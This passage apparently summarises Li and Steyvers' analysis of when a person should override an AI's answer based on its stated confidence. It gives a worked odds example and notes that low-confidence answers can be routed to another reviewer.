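Li and Steyvers also derive that a person should override the AI when her own odds of being right are higher than the AI's, given its stated confidence. If she is right 55% of the time and the AI 66%, she should override it only when its confidence is at a level at least 1.6 times as common among its wrong answers as among its right ones. If she has almost no chance of being right alone, she should never substitute her own answer, so even a perfect confidence score can't improve her choice. The score becomes useful again if she can send the AI's least confident answers to another person or a different system.
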